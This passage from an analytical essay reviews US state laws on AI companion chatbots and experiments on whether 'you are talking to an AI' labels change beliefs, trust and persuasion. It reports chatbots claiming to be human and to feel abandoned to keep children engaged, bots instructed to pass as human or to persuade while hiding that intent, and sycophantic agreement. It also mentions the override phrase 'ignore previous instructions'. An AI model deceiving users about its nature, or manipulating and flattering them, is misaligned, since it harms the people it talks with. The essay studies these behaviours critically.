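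"Reasonable measures" is a looser standard than a ban. If a chatbot tells a child once that it feels lonely, the operator may still have complied, provided the operator made a serious effort to prevent such replies. This standard suits chatbots because nobody fully controls their output, but it leaves courts to decide how much effort is enough.

SB 1119 makes it harder for operators to avoid knowing a user's age. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that they must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for children. For apps, operators will mostly rely on an age bracket passed on by the phone or app store. For chatbots in a web browser, operators could not rely on a user's own statement of age under California's draft regulations. An operator that identifies children and keeps them out avoids most of the other duties.

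Unlike SB 243, the new law should produce some evidence. By January 1, 2028, operators must test, on samples of children and parents, whether people can find and use the safety features, and repeat the tests every two years. The tests should show whether children notice the controls, but not whether a disclosure changes how attached they feel.

Independent audits, the earliest due by January 1, 2029, must also describe the tests operators ran to see how well their protective measures work. The public will see only high-level summaries of the audits. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including the makers of many specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

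### Six months without a reminder

SB 1119 appears to leave California without a reminder duty for minors in the first half of 2027. Its repeal of SB 243's provisions has no delayed start, so it takes effect with the rest of the act on January 1, but the section containing the new notice doesn't take effect until July 1. Eichen and Leong give the same two dates and confirm the repeal.

From January 1 to June 30, an operator would still have to give the general notice when a reasonable person would be misled. Neither act would require it to remind a 14-year-old who already knows that the companion is an AI, or to tell that user to take a break. SB 243's requirement to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content for minors would also lapse for those six months.

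SB 300, another bill on companion chatbots, did not fill the gap. It went to the inactive file on August 30, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026). The six-month gap in reminders for minors looks more like a drafting oversight than a deliberate choice, since the same legislators required new reminders from July. Operators that built a three-hour notice for SB 243 can leave it running. If some switch it off while others keep it, researchers could compare how long minors' sessions last in the two groups, but only if the companies share the data.

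### New York's S9051B

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. The law's text, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or experiencing human emotions. It also bars outputs that imply a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user or encourage secrecy.

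Several of the other prohibitions cover behaviors that help attachment form. A chatbot may not ask a minor unprompted questions about feelings. It also may not use information about the minor's health, well-being or personal life that is more than 12 hours old or comes from an earlier session. These rules restrict two of the three behaviors that define an AI companion under Article 47. For minors, New York has therefore moved from requiring a notice on these products to banning much of the behavior that defines them.

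S9051B also applies to many more systems than Article 47 does. It covers generative AI with a conversational interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which would include general assistants, but it exempts tools confined to purposes such as customer service or research. Operators can accept a user's claim to be under 18 but must verify a claim to be an adult, so an adult who refuses an age check gets the restricted version.

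LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul promised minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the prohibitions were broad and somewhat undefined, which left it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ended. For example, the law bars outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions". If a student asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, the reply "I prefer the second" might break the law, while "the second is clearer" probably would not, even though both give the same advice.

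CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked for a veto of S9051B. It argued that the bill did not account for Article 47, the companion law New York had only just brought into force, and that it should cover only children under 13, because a 16-year-old doing research needs a wider range of material than a seven-year-old playing games. The complaint about duplication has some force, as New York had less than a year's experience with Article 47. But the two laws can operate together, because S9051B expressly leaves Article 47 in place. Minors who use an AI companion in New York will still receive the three-hour notice, and the chatbot will no longer be allowed to contradict it.

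### The main requirements compared

The table lists the rules in New York and California. It shows SB 243's rules for minors separately from its rules for users in general, because SB 1119 repeals only the rules for minors.

| Law | Who gets a notice | When | What the notice must convey | Claims to be human | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 (since November 2025) | All users | At the start, up to once a day, then at least every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human | No specific ban | Attorney general: up to $15,000 a day |
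| California, SB 243, general rule (since January 2026) | Users of a chatbot that would mislead a reasonable person | No set interval | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | No specific ban | Lawsuits by injured people: at least $1,000 per violation |
| California, SB 243, rule for minors (2026 only) | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours, plus a disclosure with no set timing | Take a break; the chatbot is artificially generated and not human | No specific ban | Same as the general rule |
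| California, SB 1119 (notice from July 2027) | Users under 18, or everyone if the operator doesn't determine ages | Periodically during extended interactions | The user is interacting with AI, in terms suited to a child | Operator must take reasonable measures to prevent them | Public prosecutors: up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one; lawsuits by harmed children |
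| New York, S9051B (from January 2027) | No new notice; Article 47 still applies | Same as Article 47 | Same as Article 47 | Banned for minors and for users whose age the operator hasn't checked | Attorney general: up to $25,000 per violation |

### Why legislators went beyond notices

The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119 gave legislators reasons to doubt that notices were enough. It cited Fraser and colleagues, who wrote that users often know companion chatbots aren't real people but find the relationship meaningful anyway. It also quoted Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, who believed that the products' design made them seem misleadingly human despite reminders that the chatbots weren't real. Ellison was giving his judgment rather than reporting a measured effect, but he was criticizing the kind of reminder that SB 243 relied on.

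The committee also cited a letter to AI companies from 42 state attorneys general. It included parents' reports of chatbots that claimed to be real people and to feel abandoned in order to keep children talking. A child in such a conversation might read hundreds of affectionate messages in the three hours between notices. Banning these claims stops the chatbot from contradicting the notice, which could make the notice more believable and the chatbot less manipulative.

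This suggests that legislators had come to see notices as insufficient for children, though not necessarily useless. California could have let its old notice lapse, but it wrote a new one and asked for wording that children would understand. New York kept Article 47 in force. All 12 states with companion laws require disclosure, including those that also restrict design.

Legislators also had not seen the notices fail. When the committee analyzed SB 1119 on July 1, 2026, SB 243 had been in force for six months. Operators' first annual reports were still a year away, and those reports won't cover reminders.

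Many legislators had wanted to restrict design from the start. In 2025 the California Legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from minors if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would amount to a total ban, and signed SB 243 the same month. California therefore started with notices partly because a stricter bill had failed. When he vetoed AB 1064, Newsom promised to work on another bill the following year, which became SB 1119.

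Public pressure grew in the meantime. The committee listed deaths and violent attacks that families, investigators or court filings had linked to chatbots. OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on the subject in early 2026, then dropped it after critics objected to its content and to how they had introduced it. These events would have pushed legislators toward stronger rules whether or not reminders worked. Most of the harms on the committee's list involved what chatbots had encouraged people to do, which an identity disclosure was unlikely to prevent.

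Both states have been far more hesitant to restrict companion chatbots for adults. Once an operator has established that a user is over 18, neither New York nor California stops a companion from professing love, remembering every conversation or urging the user to stay. Legislators may think notices are enough for adults, or they may be unwilling to decide what kind of relationship an adult can have with a chatbot.

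## Experiments on whether a label corrects false beliefs and changes trust

A label can correct a false belief only in people who think the bot is human. Its benefit therefore depends first on how often people make that mistake without a label, which ranges from almost never to most of the time, depending on the setting.

### How often people mistake a bot for a human

In the HeartBot trial, 92 American women texted with a bot that taught them about the symptoms and risks of heart attacks. The bot gave its name as HeartBot but never explicitly said it was an AI. Four to six weeks later, the researchers asked the women whether they had texted with a human or an AI chatbot. *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* (Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 of them (34%) answered "human".

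HeartBot's developers wrote its messages by hand rather than using a large language model, so the mistake does not depend on recent advances in AI. Experience with chatbots didn't seem to help, since 55% of the women who got it wrong had used one before, compared with 59% of those who got it right. The women who got it wrong found the messages more natural and human-like (5.7 versus 4.9 on a seven-point scale). Suzuki and colleagues think human-like messages led women to see the bot as a person, but the belief could also have affected the ratings, since a woman who believes she texted a nurse will probably remember the messages as human.

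The 34% is a rough figure. With 92 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 43%. The question also came weeks after a single chat that averaged 13 minutes, and it had no "not sure" option. If a fifth of the women had forgotten and guessed at random, their guesses would have produced 10 of the 34 percentage points.

Suzuki and colleagues recommend explicit and repeated disclosure. Their results support making disclosure explicit, because a name with "bot" in it clearly wasn't enough. But no group in the trial saw an explicit notice, so the trial doesn't show how many women's beliefs one notice would have corrected, or whether a second would have helped.

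Language models can do much better than HeartBot when instructed to pass as human. In the standard Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then picks the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on 1,023 five-minute games with students and paid online participants. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, judges picked it over the real human 73% of the time. With only a brief instruction to convince the judge that it was human, it won 36% of games. The chatbot ELIZA won 23%, partly because some judges didn't think an AI would be so rude.

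Even in 15-minute games, which gave judges more time, GPT-5 with the same persona won 59% of the time. Judges who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots did no better than others. The most successful judges made strange remarks or tried known tricks for derailing a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions.

Laws like Utah's generally require disclosure only when a customer asks. Jones and Bergen found that judges asked outright whether they were talking to a human in only 19% of these games, although their entire task was to find the human. Ordinary customers, who have no such task, presumably ask less often.

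In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report 36 games in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, in which judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. They had wrongly expected Finnish to be harder for a model to fake, since it has less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Judges who relied on the language itself, especially colloquial phrasing, were wrong more often than right, so many people apparently still think slang is a sign of a human.

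Not every test comes out this way. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, using the older GPT-4, and only one participant misidentified it. They call the claims that language models have passed premature. The model and its instructions probably account for part of the disagreement, since they made a large difference in Jones and Bergen's games. Speech also seems easier to judge than text, at least for now. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, human judges answered correctly about 73% of the time.

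Turing-test results are a poor guide to how many customers or app users a bot deceives. The judges knew that one of the two parties was a machine, which should have made them more suspicious than an ordinary user, but the model was set up to fool them, and most commercial chatbots aren't. The 73% also comes from a forced choice in which guessing would give 50%. People also mistake humans for machines. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier test with one partner at a time, in which judges accepted humans as human only 66% of the time.

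Products that openly present themselves as AI are at the other end of the range. In a 2026 experiment on chatbot persuasion, almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI even without a label.

### Why the starting rate matters

Suppose an operator shows a notice to 1,000 people, and it corrects 80% of the users who are mistaken. The 80% and the two lower starting rates in the table are made up for illustration.

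| Users who think the bot is human | Mistaken before the notice | Corrected | Still mistaken | Notices shown for each person corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34%, as in the HeartBot trial | 340 | 272 | 68 | About 4 |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 125 |

The same notice corrects 34 times as many people in the first row as in the last. It can still be worth showing in the last row, because it costs little and the eight people it corrects may have been badly deceived. But the two it fails to correct might be the ones who most need help, if whatever led them to believe in the companion also leads them to dismiss the notice.

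The starting rate also affects how to read experiments on trust. Suppose learning the truth lowers a person's trust by one point on a five-point scale, and the notice has no effect on people who already knew. In the first row, average trust would fall by 0.27 points, which a decent-sized experiment could detect. In the last row, it would fall by 0.008 points, which almost no experiment could detect. An experiment on an openly labeled chatbot measures how a reminder affects people who already know, so it may find no effect even if the notice greatly lowers the trust of anyone who was deceived.

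### Two experiments from 2019

The best-known evidence that disclosure changes behavior comes from a field experiment older than today's chatbots, which Xueming Luo of Temple University and three colleagues reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019). They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a voice bot or a human worker. The customers belonged to a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the paper's publisher, INFORMS.

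The bot sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones when customers weren't told that the caller was a bot. Purchases fell by more than 79.7% when the call opened with a disclosure. For every 100 sales the undisclosed bot made, the disclosed bot would make about 20 and an inexperienced worker about 25.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and had shorter calls. They also thought the bot was less knowledgeable and empathetic, although its calls followed the same kind of structure. The drop was smaller among customers with previous experience with AI, and when the disclosure came later.

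*Machines vs. Humans* presents late disclosure as beneficial to companies, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a disclosure law. A customer who learns that the caller is a bot only after warming to it has already made part of the decision under a false belief. The EU rules this strategy out by requiring disclosure no later than the first interaction.

The size of the drop also suggests that many customers had believed the undisclosed bot was human. If disclosure put off only customers who would otherwise have thought the caller was human, those customers must have accounted for at least 80% of the undisclosed bot's sales. Some of the drop may have come from people who already had suspicions, or who hang up on any call that begins by announcing a robot, but it is hard to explain such a large effect by these groups alone.

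In the other experiment, also published in 2019, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma (*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*). In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

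About half of the participants played against a bot and half against another person. The researchers told some of each group the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite, which produced four groups:

- 188 played a bot and knew it
- 160 played a bot that they thought was a human
- 170 played a human and knew it
- 180 played a human that they thought was a bot

This design separates the effect of the label from the effect of the partner. The bot played well because it rewarded cooperation, tolerated occasional defections and punished long runs of them. People cooperated with it in 46% of rounds, compared with 41% when their partner was human. But believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to eliminate the bot's advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but the gap became significant in the second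 and third rounds and persisted even though the bot kept cooperating.

The researchers then told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that players do better if they treat it like a human. They behaved almost exactly as if they hadn't received the advice. It seems hard to talk people out of this reaction, at least with one sentence.

In both experiments, people noticed the label, believed it and acted on it. In the game, they believed it even when it was false. But neither setting resembles a long relationship with an AI companion. The sales call was an unsolicited pitch from a stranger, and the game involved no conversation. Participants in 2019 also had little experience with AI that was good at anything they cared about.

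### Newer results on trust

No one seems to have repeated the sales experiment with a language model. The closest newer result is a field experiment in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), in which a Chinese freight platform used a voice bot to call 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%.

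That is a far smaller effect than Luo's 79.7%, but Luo measured whether customers bought something, while this experiment measured whether drivers responded to a platform they already worked with, which might have been offering them a job. I expect people to care less about who is calling when they want what the caller is offering. Growing familiarity with bots could also explain the difference, but two experiments that measured different outcomes can't establish that.

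Xu and colleagues also tested a bot that used interjections and filler words, as Google's Duplex does. These raised the response rate by over 5.6% and drivers' stated willingness to accept an order by over 10.1%. They still improved results when the bot disclosed what it was. An operator can therefore comply with a disclosure rule and recover at least some of the response lost to disclosure by making the bot sound more human.

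The most widely reported recent work, *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), studied people who admit to using AI in their work, not bots that identify themselves. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, these admissions consistently reduced trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that in these experiments students' trust fell 16% when a professor admitted using AI for grading, and clients' trust fell 20% when a graphic designer admitted using it. Softer wording, such as adding that a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent the loss. Neither did familiarity with AI, although it had reduced the effect on Luo's customers.

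In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), the same two researchers looked for the reason. Participants thought that people who disclosed using AI were doing their jobs in an unusual way, and so saw them as less committed and less authentic. This explanation fits a manager who uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants, but it doesn't fit a companion chatbot very well, because users have no reason to think the chatbot is handing off its own work. The findings are more relevant to a therapist or shop assistant who lets an AI write messages under a human name.

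*CompanionSim* (2026) tested simulated companion chatbots, which are closer to the products that the newer laws cover. Participants rated chatbots that said they were AI as less likable and had less cognitive trust in them, meaning confidence in their competence and reliability. The paper reports no such drop in affective (emotional) trust, although other behaviors, such as invalidating the user, did reduce it. Because participants judged simulated chatbots rather than companions of their own, their ratings reflect first impressions.

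*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared different levels of detail about the use of AI in news articles and found that only some disclosures reduced trust. About two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version. Readers may reasonably want information that makes them trust an article less.

### Correct beliefs, lower trust and better-judged trust

A notice can correct a user's belief about whether they are talking to a bot, reduce their trust in the bot, or help them judge when to trust it, so that they rely on it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. It can have any one of these effects without the others, though discussions of these experiments often treat them as one.

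A label can lower a user's trust in a chatbot without improving their judgment of its advice. Suppose a chatbot gives a user 20 pieces of advice, 14 right and 6 wrong, and the user follows all of them. If a label makes the user more wary, so that they follow only half, chosen without regard to quality, they will on average follow 7 right pieces and 3 wrong ones. They avoid three mistakes but lose seven pieces of good advice, and 70% of the advice they follow is still right, as before. Their judgment would have improved if they had instead followed 12 of the right pieces and 2 of the wrong ones.

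An experiment can detect that kind of improvement only if it includes both right and wrong answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a suitable design. Participants see a chatbot's answer and rate how much they trust it, then learn whether it was correct and rate it again. The researchers compared indicators attached to the answers, such as language expressing confidence and icons showing the sources. A good indicator should widen the gap between trust in correct and incorrect answers before participants learn which are correct.

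An identity disclosure is badly suited to helping users tell good advice from bad, because "You are talking to an AI" appears above both. It can improve a user's judgment only if the user already knows what AI tends to get wrong and checks those things more carefully. In interviews for *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, however, readers said they checked an article's sources mainly because the topic interested them, and only secondarily because of trust.

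The 2019 experiments measured neither kind of judgment directly, but both suggest that people judged the bot less favorably because it was a bot. The sales bot was as competent as a proficient worker, yet customers thought it less knowledgeable once they knew it was a bot. In the game, people continued to cooperate less with the bot even though it had given them good reasons to cooperate.

### When lower trust protects and when it costs

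Whether a fall in trust is good for the user depends on what the bot is used for. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 people that they would spend a week chatting with two other people, but one of the two was a language model. Participants trusted the model more than the human, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human partner. The sample is very small, and the study didn't test the effect of disclosure. But if people trust a bot that much when they think it is human, anything that lowers their trust could protect them from a bot used to harm them.

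Scammers won't label their bots, so a label is most likely to help users dealing with a company that obeys the law but wants to sell them something they don't need. Customers may have been better off without some of the 80% of purchases that disappeared in Luo's experiment, but we can't tell how many from sales figures alone.

HeartBot shows the opposite risk. It gave information that heart specialists had helped to write and test. A woman who knew it was a machine and dismissed its description of heart attack symptoms for that reason could delay calling an ambulance.

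In the cooperation game, distrust was associated with lower earnings. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people who cooperated more with the bot also earned more (a correlation of 0.58). The bot also lowered its payoff estimates when it played people who knew it was a bot, and as those estimates fell, it became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Something similar could happen at a help desk, where a customer who gives a labeled bot curt, incomplete answers will probably get worse help.

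### Why an honest company might keep quiet

These results give companies a commercial reason not to disclose, even when their bots perform well. Luo said in Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020) that sales can fall by nearly 80% if customers learn that "it's just a robot on the line". A company that discloses voluntarily takes that loss, while a competitor with an equally good but unlabeled bot does not.

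A law that applies to everyone could remove the competitor's advantage. But if Schilke and Reimann's results carry over to bots, it would not remove the loss of trust itself, because they found the same loss whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary. If some companies ignore the law, those that obey it bear the loss. Schilke and Reimann warn that this loss can encourage concealment and punish people who comply, even when their work is just as good.

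The risk of getting caught, however, gives companies a reason to disclose. According to Ober, trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person admitted it. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust in a company by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 30. Concealment then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. The Turing-test results suggest that customers won't often expose a well-instructed bot by themselves, so the threat has to come mostly from regulators, journalists or employees. California's 2019 law has probably added very little to that threat, since there is no enforcement action on record.

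Companies that market their companion apps as AI have much less incentive to leave out a disclosure notice, because their customers already know they are talking to a bot and a notice would do little to reduce their trust. Companies have the most to lose from disclosure when their bots pass as salespeople, support staff or strangers online, which is also where false beliefs are most common.

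## Experiments on whether a label weakens persuasion

A label can make people trust a chatbot less without making its arguments less convincing, so researchers measure persuasion separately. They usually ask people for their opinion on an issue, have them chat with a bot or read a message that argues for one side, and then ask again. If a label weakens persuasion, people who see it should change their minds less than those who don't.

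### An AI label compared with a statement of intent

The most direct test is reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). The researchers ran it in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure rule began to apply. They asked 1,500 British adults to rate their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100. Each participant then chatted with a bot that argued for the policy, in what the researchers described as outreach from a campaign. The bot used an OpenAI model instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. Participants had to complete two rounds of messages and could continue for up to six.

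The bot had the same instructions for everyone, and the server running it had no information about who had seen which disclosure.

| Group | What participants saw | Average shift toward the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No label (509 people) | A plain chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label (494 people) | A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, stating that the partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, then a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 points |
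| AI label plus intent (497 people) | The same card, plus the policy the bot would argue for, its instructions word for word, and a warning that it would not admit to persuading; then a banner about its purpose | 6.3 points |

The AI label did not reduce persuasion. The labeled group's average shift was half a point larger, but that group started slightly less favorable to the policies and so had more room to move. After adjusting for this, the difference was 0.06 points.

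Rauchfleisch and Jungherr confirmed with an equivalence test that the label made little difference. They had set limits of 3.7 points in either direction (an effect size of 0.15), and the 90% confidence interval of −1.97 to 2.08 was well within them. The limits were generous, since 3.7 points is more than a quarter of the 12.6-point persuasive effect. But the interval indicates that the label probably removed no more than about a sixth of that effect.

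A likely explanation for this result is that the label told participants nothing new. When the researchers asked whom they had talked with, 98 to 99% of every group said an AI chatbot, including the group with no label. Almost 30% of the unlabeled group even remembered seeing a label. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and 97.8% of the labeled group remembered the label afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it.

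The experiment therefore provides little evidence about deceived users. Even if the label had completely protected the 2% of people who would otherwise have been wrong or unsure about the bot, the average shift would have fallen by only 0.25 points, far too little to detect.

The intent disclosure, by contrast, cut persuasion roughly in half, by 6.8 points compared with either of the other groups (95% interval from about 4 to 9). Estimated persuasion was lower for all 60 policies, even though only 79% of the people who saw the disclosure remembered it afterwards.

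### Labels that do tell people something new

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested a label on people who mostly didn't know AI was involved. In 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about the author.

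Only 31% of the people who saw no label thought that AI had written the message, while 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The label therefore corrected or settled many readers' beliefs about who wrote the message, but it didn't change how much the message persuaded them. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the AI-label and no-label groups differed by 0.1 points.

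The 95% interval for that difference ran from −1.7 to 2.0. If the label affected only the roughly 64% of readers who learned something from it, a true effect at the bottom of that range would make each of them about 2.7 points harder to persuade. The data are therefore consistent with a modest protective effect, but not with one close to the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found from disclosing intent. The word "expert" in the label may also have offset some distrust of AI, as Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge.

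A similar result comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and GPT-4o argued against it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the "AI" and "expert" groups.

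The label "expert" didn't explicitly mean a human, and the deception only partly worked. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the bot persuaded people with facts and evidence, which would work equally well coming from a human who could produce them.

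### Studies that find a penalty for AI labels

Other researchers have found that AI labels do make messages less effective. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, describes this as a common finding. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments measured and what they compared the AI label with.

Many of the studies in that survey asked people to judge a message or its source and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. In one, readers thought a source was less competent once they knew it was an AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were equally willing to use it. In others, people preferred vaccine messages from human authorities, or judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI. These ratings are a poor substitute for measuring persuasion because, as Gallegos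 and colleagues point out, earlier research found that political messages people rate highly don't necessarily change more minds.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation* reports the same pattern in two experiments with 1,223 people. A warning about AI sources lowered general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce how much a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning.

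Many experiments compare an AI label with a human one, but disclosure laws add an AI label where there would otherwise be no label. If people give extra weight to a human expert, an AI label will seem to weaken persuasion in that comparison even if it makes no difference compared with no label. *Artificial Influence?* may be an example. Its 1,690 participants all held a false or unsupported belief. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, those who talked with ChatGPT thought their partner was a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. The conversations generally made people less certain of their beliefs whoever they thought their partner was, but Boissin and colleagues cite the study as finding that corrections worked better with the human-expert label.

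Still, comparing an AI with a supposed human is the right test for a bot that would otherwise pass as one, and one such comparison produced a serious conflicting result. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had a chatbot argue with people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To make the human identities believable, they added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a person.

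If that result is right, honest disclosure would reduce such a bot's influence by almost half. But Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those who got the human label, and had no matching reason to exclude anyone from the AI group. Those who remained in the human-label group may have been unusually trusting. If the 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, including them would have shrunk the gap from 5.9 points to about 1.7. The excluded participants were similar to the others in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers didn't compare whether they were as easily persuaded.

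Ballot and colleagues think the topic explains why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. Health matters to people personally, so they may care more about who is advising them. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* offers some support for this. It describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. Attitudes toward AI may also have worsened between the two experiments. Nobody has yet tested whether the topic explains the difference by varying it while keeping the model, the labels and the exclusion rules the same.

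The medium makes a clearer difference. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images in social media posts reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. Readers who learn that a photograph of a flooded street is AI-generated can no longer treat it as evidence of a flood, but they can still judge whether an argument for flood defenses is right if they know an AI wrote it. The choice between a written message and a chat seems to matter less, since labels had no detectable effect in either the policy messages or the conspiracy dialogues.

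Prior awareness that AI was involved explains why the label had no effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but it can't explain the result for written messages, where most readers hadn't known. The evidence best supports the limited conclusion that labeling an argument as AI-made has little effect on persuasion compared with leaving it unlabeled, but that revealing a trusted, supposedly human adviser to be a bot might have a substantial effect, especially when the advice is about health.

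These results are compatible with the large fall in sales when Luo's voice bot identified itself. Luo's customers could hang up, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to complete two rounds of conversation. A label might therefore reduce a bot's influence by leading people to avoid the bot, even if it doesn't make the bot's arguments less persuasive to those who stay.

### Persuasion knowledge

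Marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 that people learn over their lives how persuasion works and use this "persuasion knowledge" to resist when they recognize an attempt. If a friend recommends a phone and you later learn that she earns a commission on each sale, you will probably wonder what she left out, even though the phone hasn't changed.

An intent disclosure lets users know whether an AI is giving a balanced summary or arguing for whoever is paying for it. They can't learn this from an identity disclosure such as "You are talking to an AI", which is true in both cases. An intent disclosure should help less when the purpose is already obvious, as with a chatbot that is named after a candidate and asks for votes.

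The participants' answers fit this explanation. After the chat, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked how aware people had been that someone was trying to persuade them. The unlabeled group averaged about 4.6 on a seven-point scale, so many participants already had some suspicion. The AI label didn't significantly change that, while the intent disclosure raised it by 0.7 points compared with the label alone. People who saw the intent disclosure also argued back more. In the chat, 15.5% of them used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in the other groups. They didn't become significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages, so the disclosure didn't work by making them give up on the chat.

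The researchers asked these questions after measuring attitudes, so the answers can't show that recognizing the persuasion attempt made people resist it. People who were unpersuaded for some other reason may have later judged the bot more manipulative.

Two other experiments give further support. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that these models may present information selectively. The warnings reduced attitude change by 48%. Some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no significant difference.

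DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party. The strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's influence by 28%, and transcripts showed that people wrote and argued more. But ChatGPT had been instructed to be truthful and was correcting economic misconceptions, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among people who firmly believed a misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% who received the strongest warning. Recognizing an attempt to persuade makes people more resistant, which can protect mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones.

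### Where warnings haven't worked

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do doesn't always help. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot was instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% of participants chose one. Warning participants that the bot would promote some products and labeling those titles "Sponsored" lowered this to 55.5%, which was not a significant difference. Random choice would have produced about 20%, so the disclosure removed perhaps a seventh of the bot's effect.

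In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives, such as a dispute about excluding someone, with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as reasonable. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw this warning trusted the chatbot less, but they were no less sure they had been in the right and no more willing to make amends. The intervals do not rule out a small benefit.

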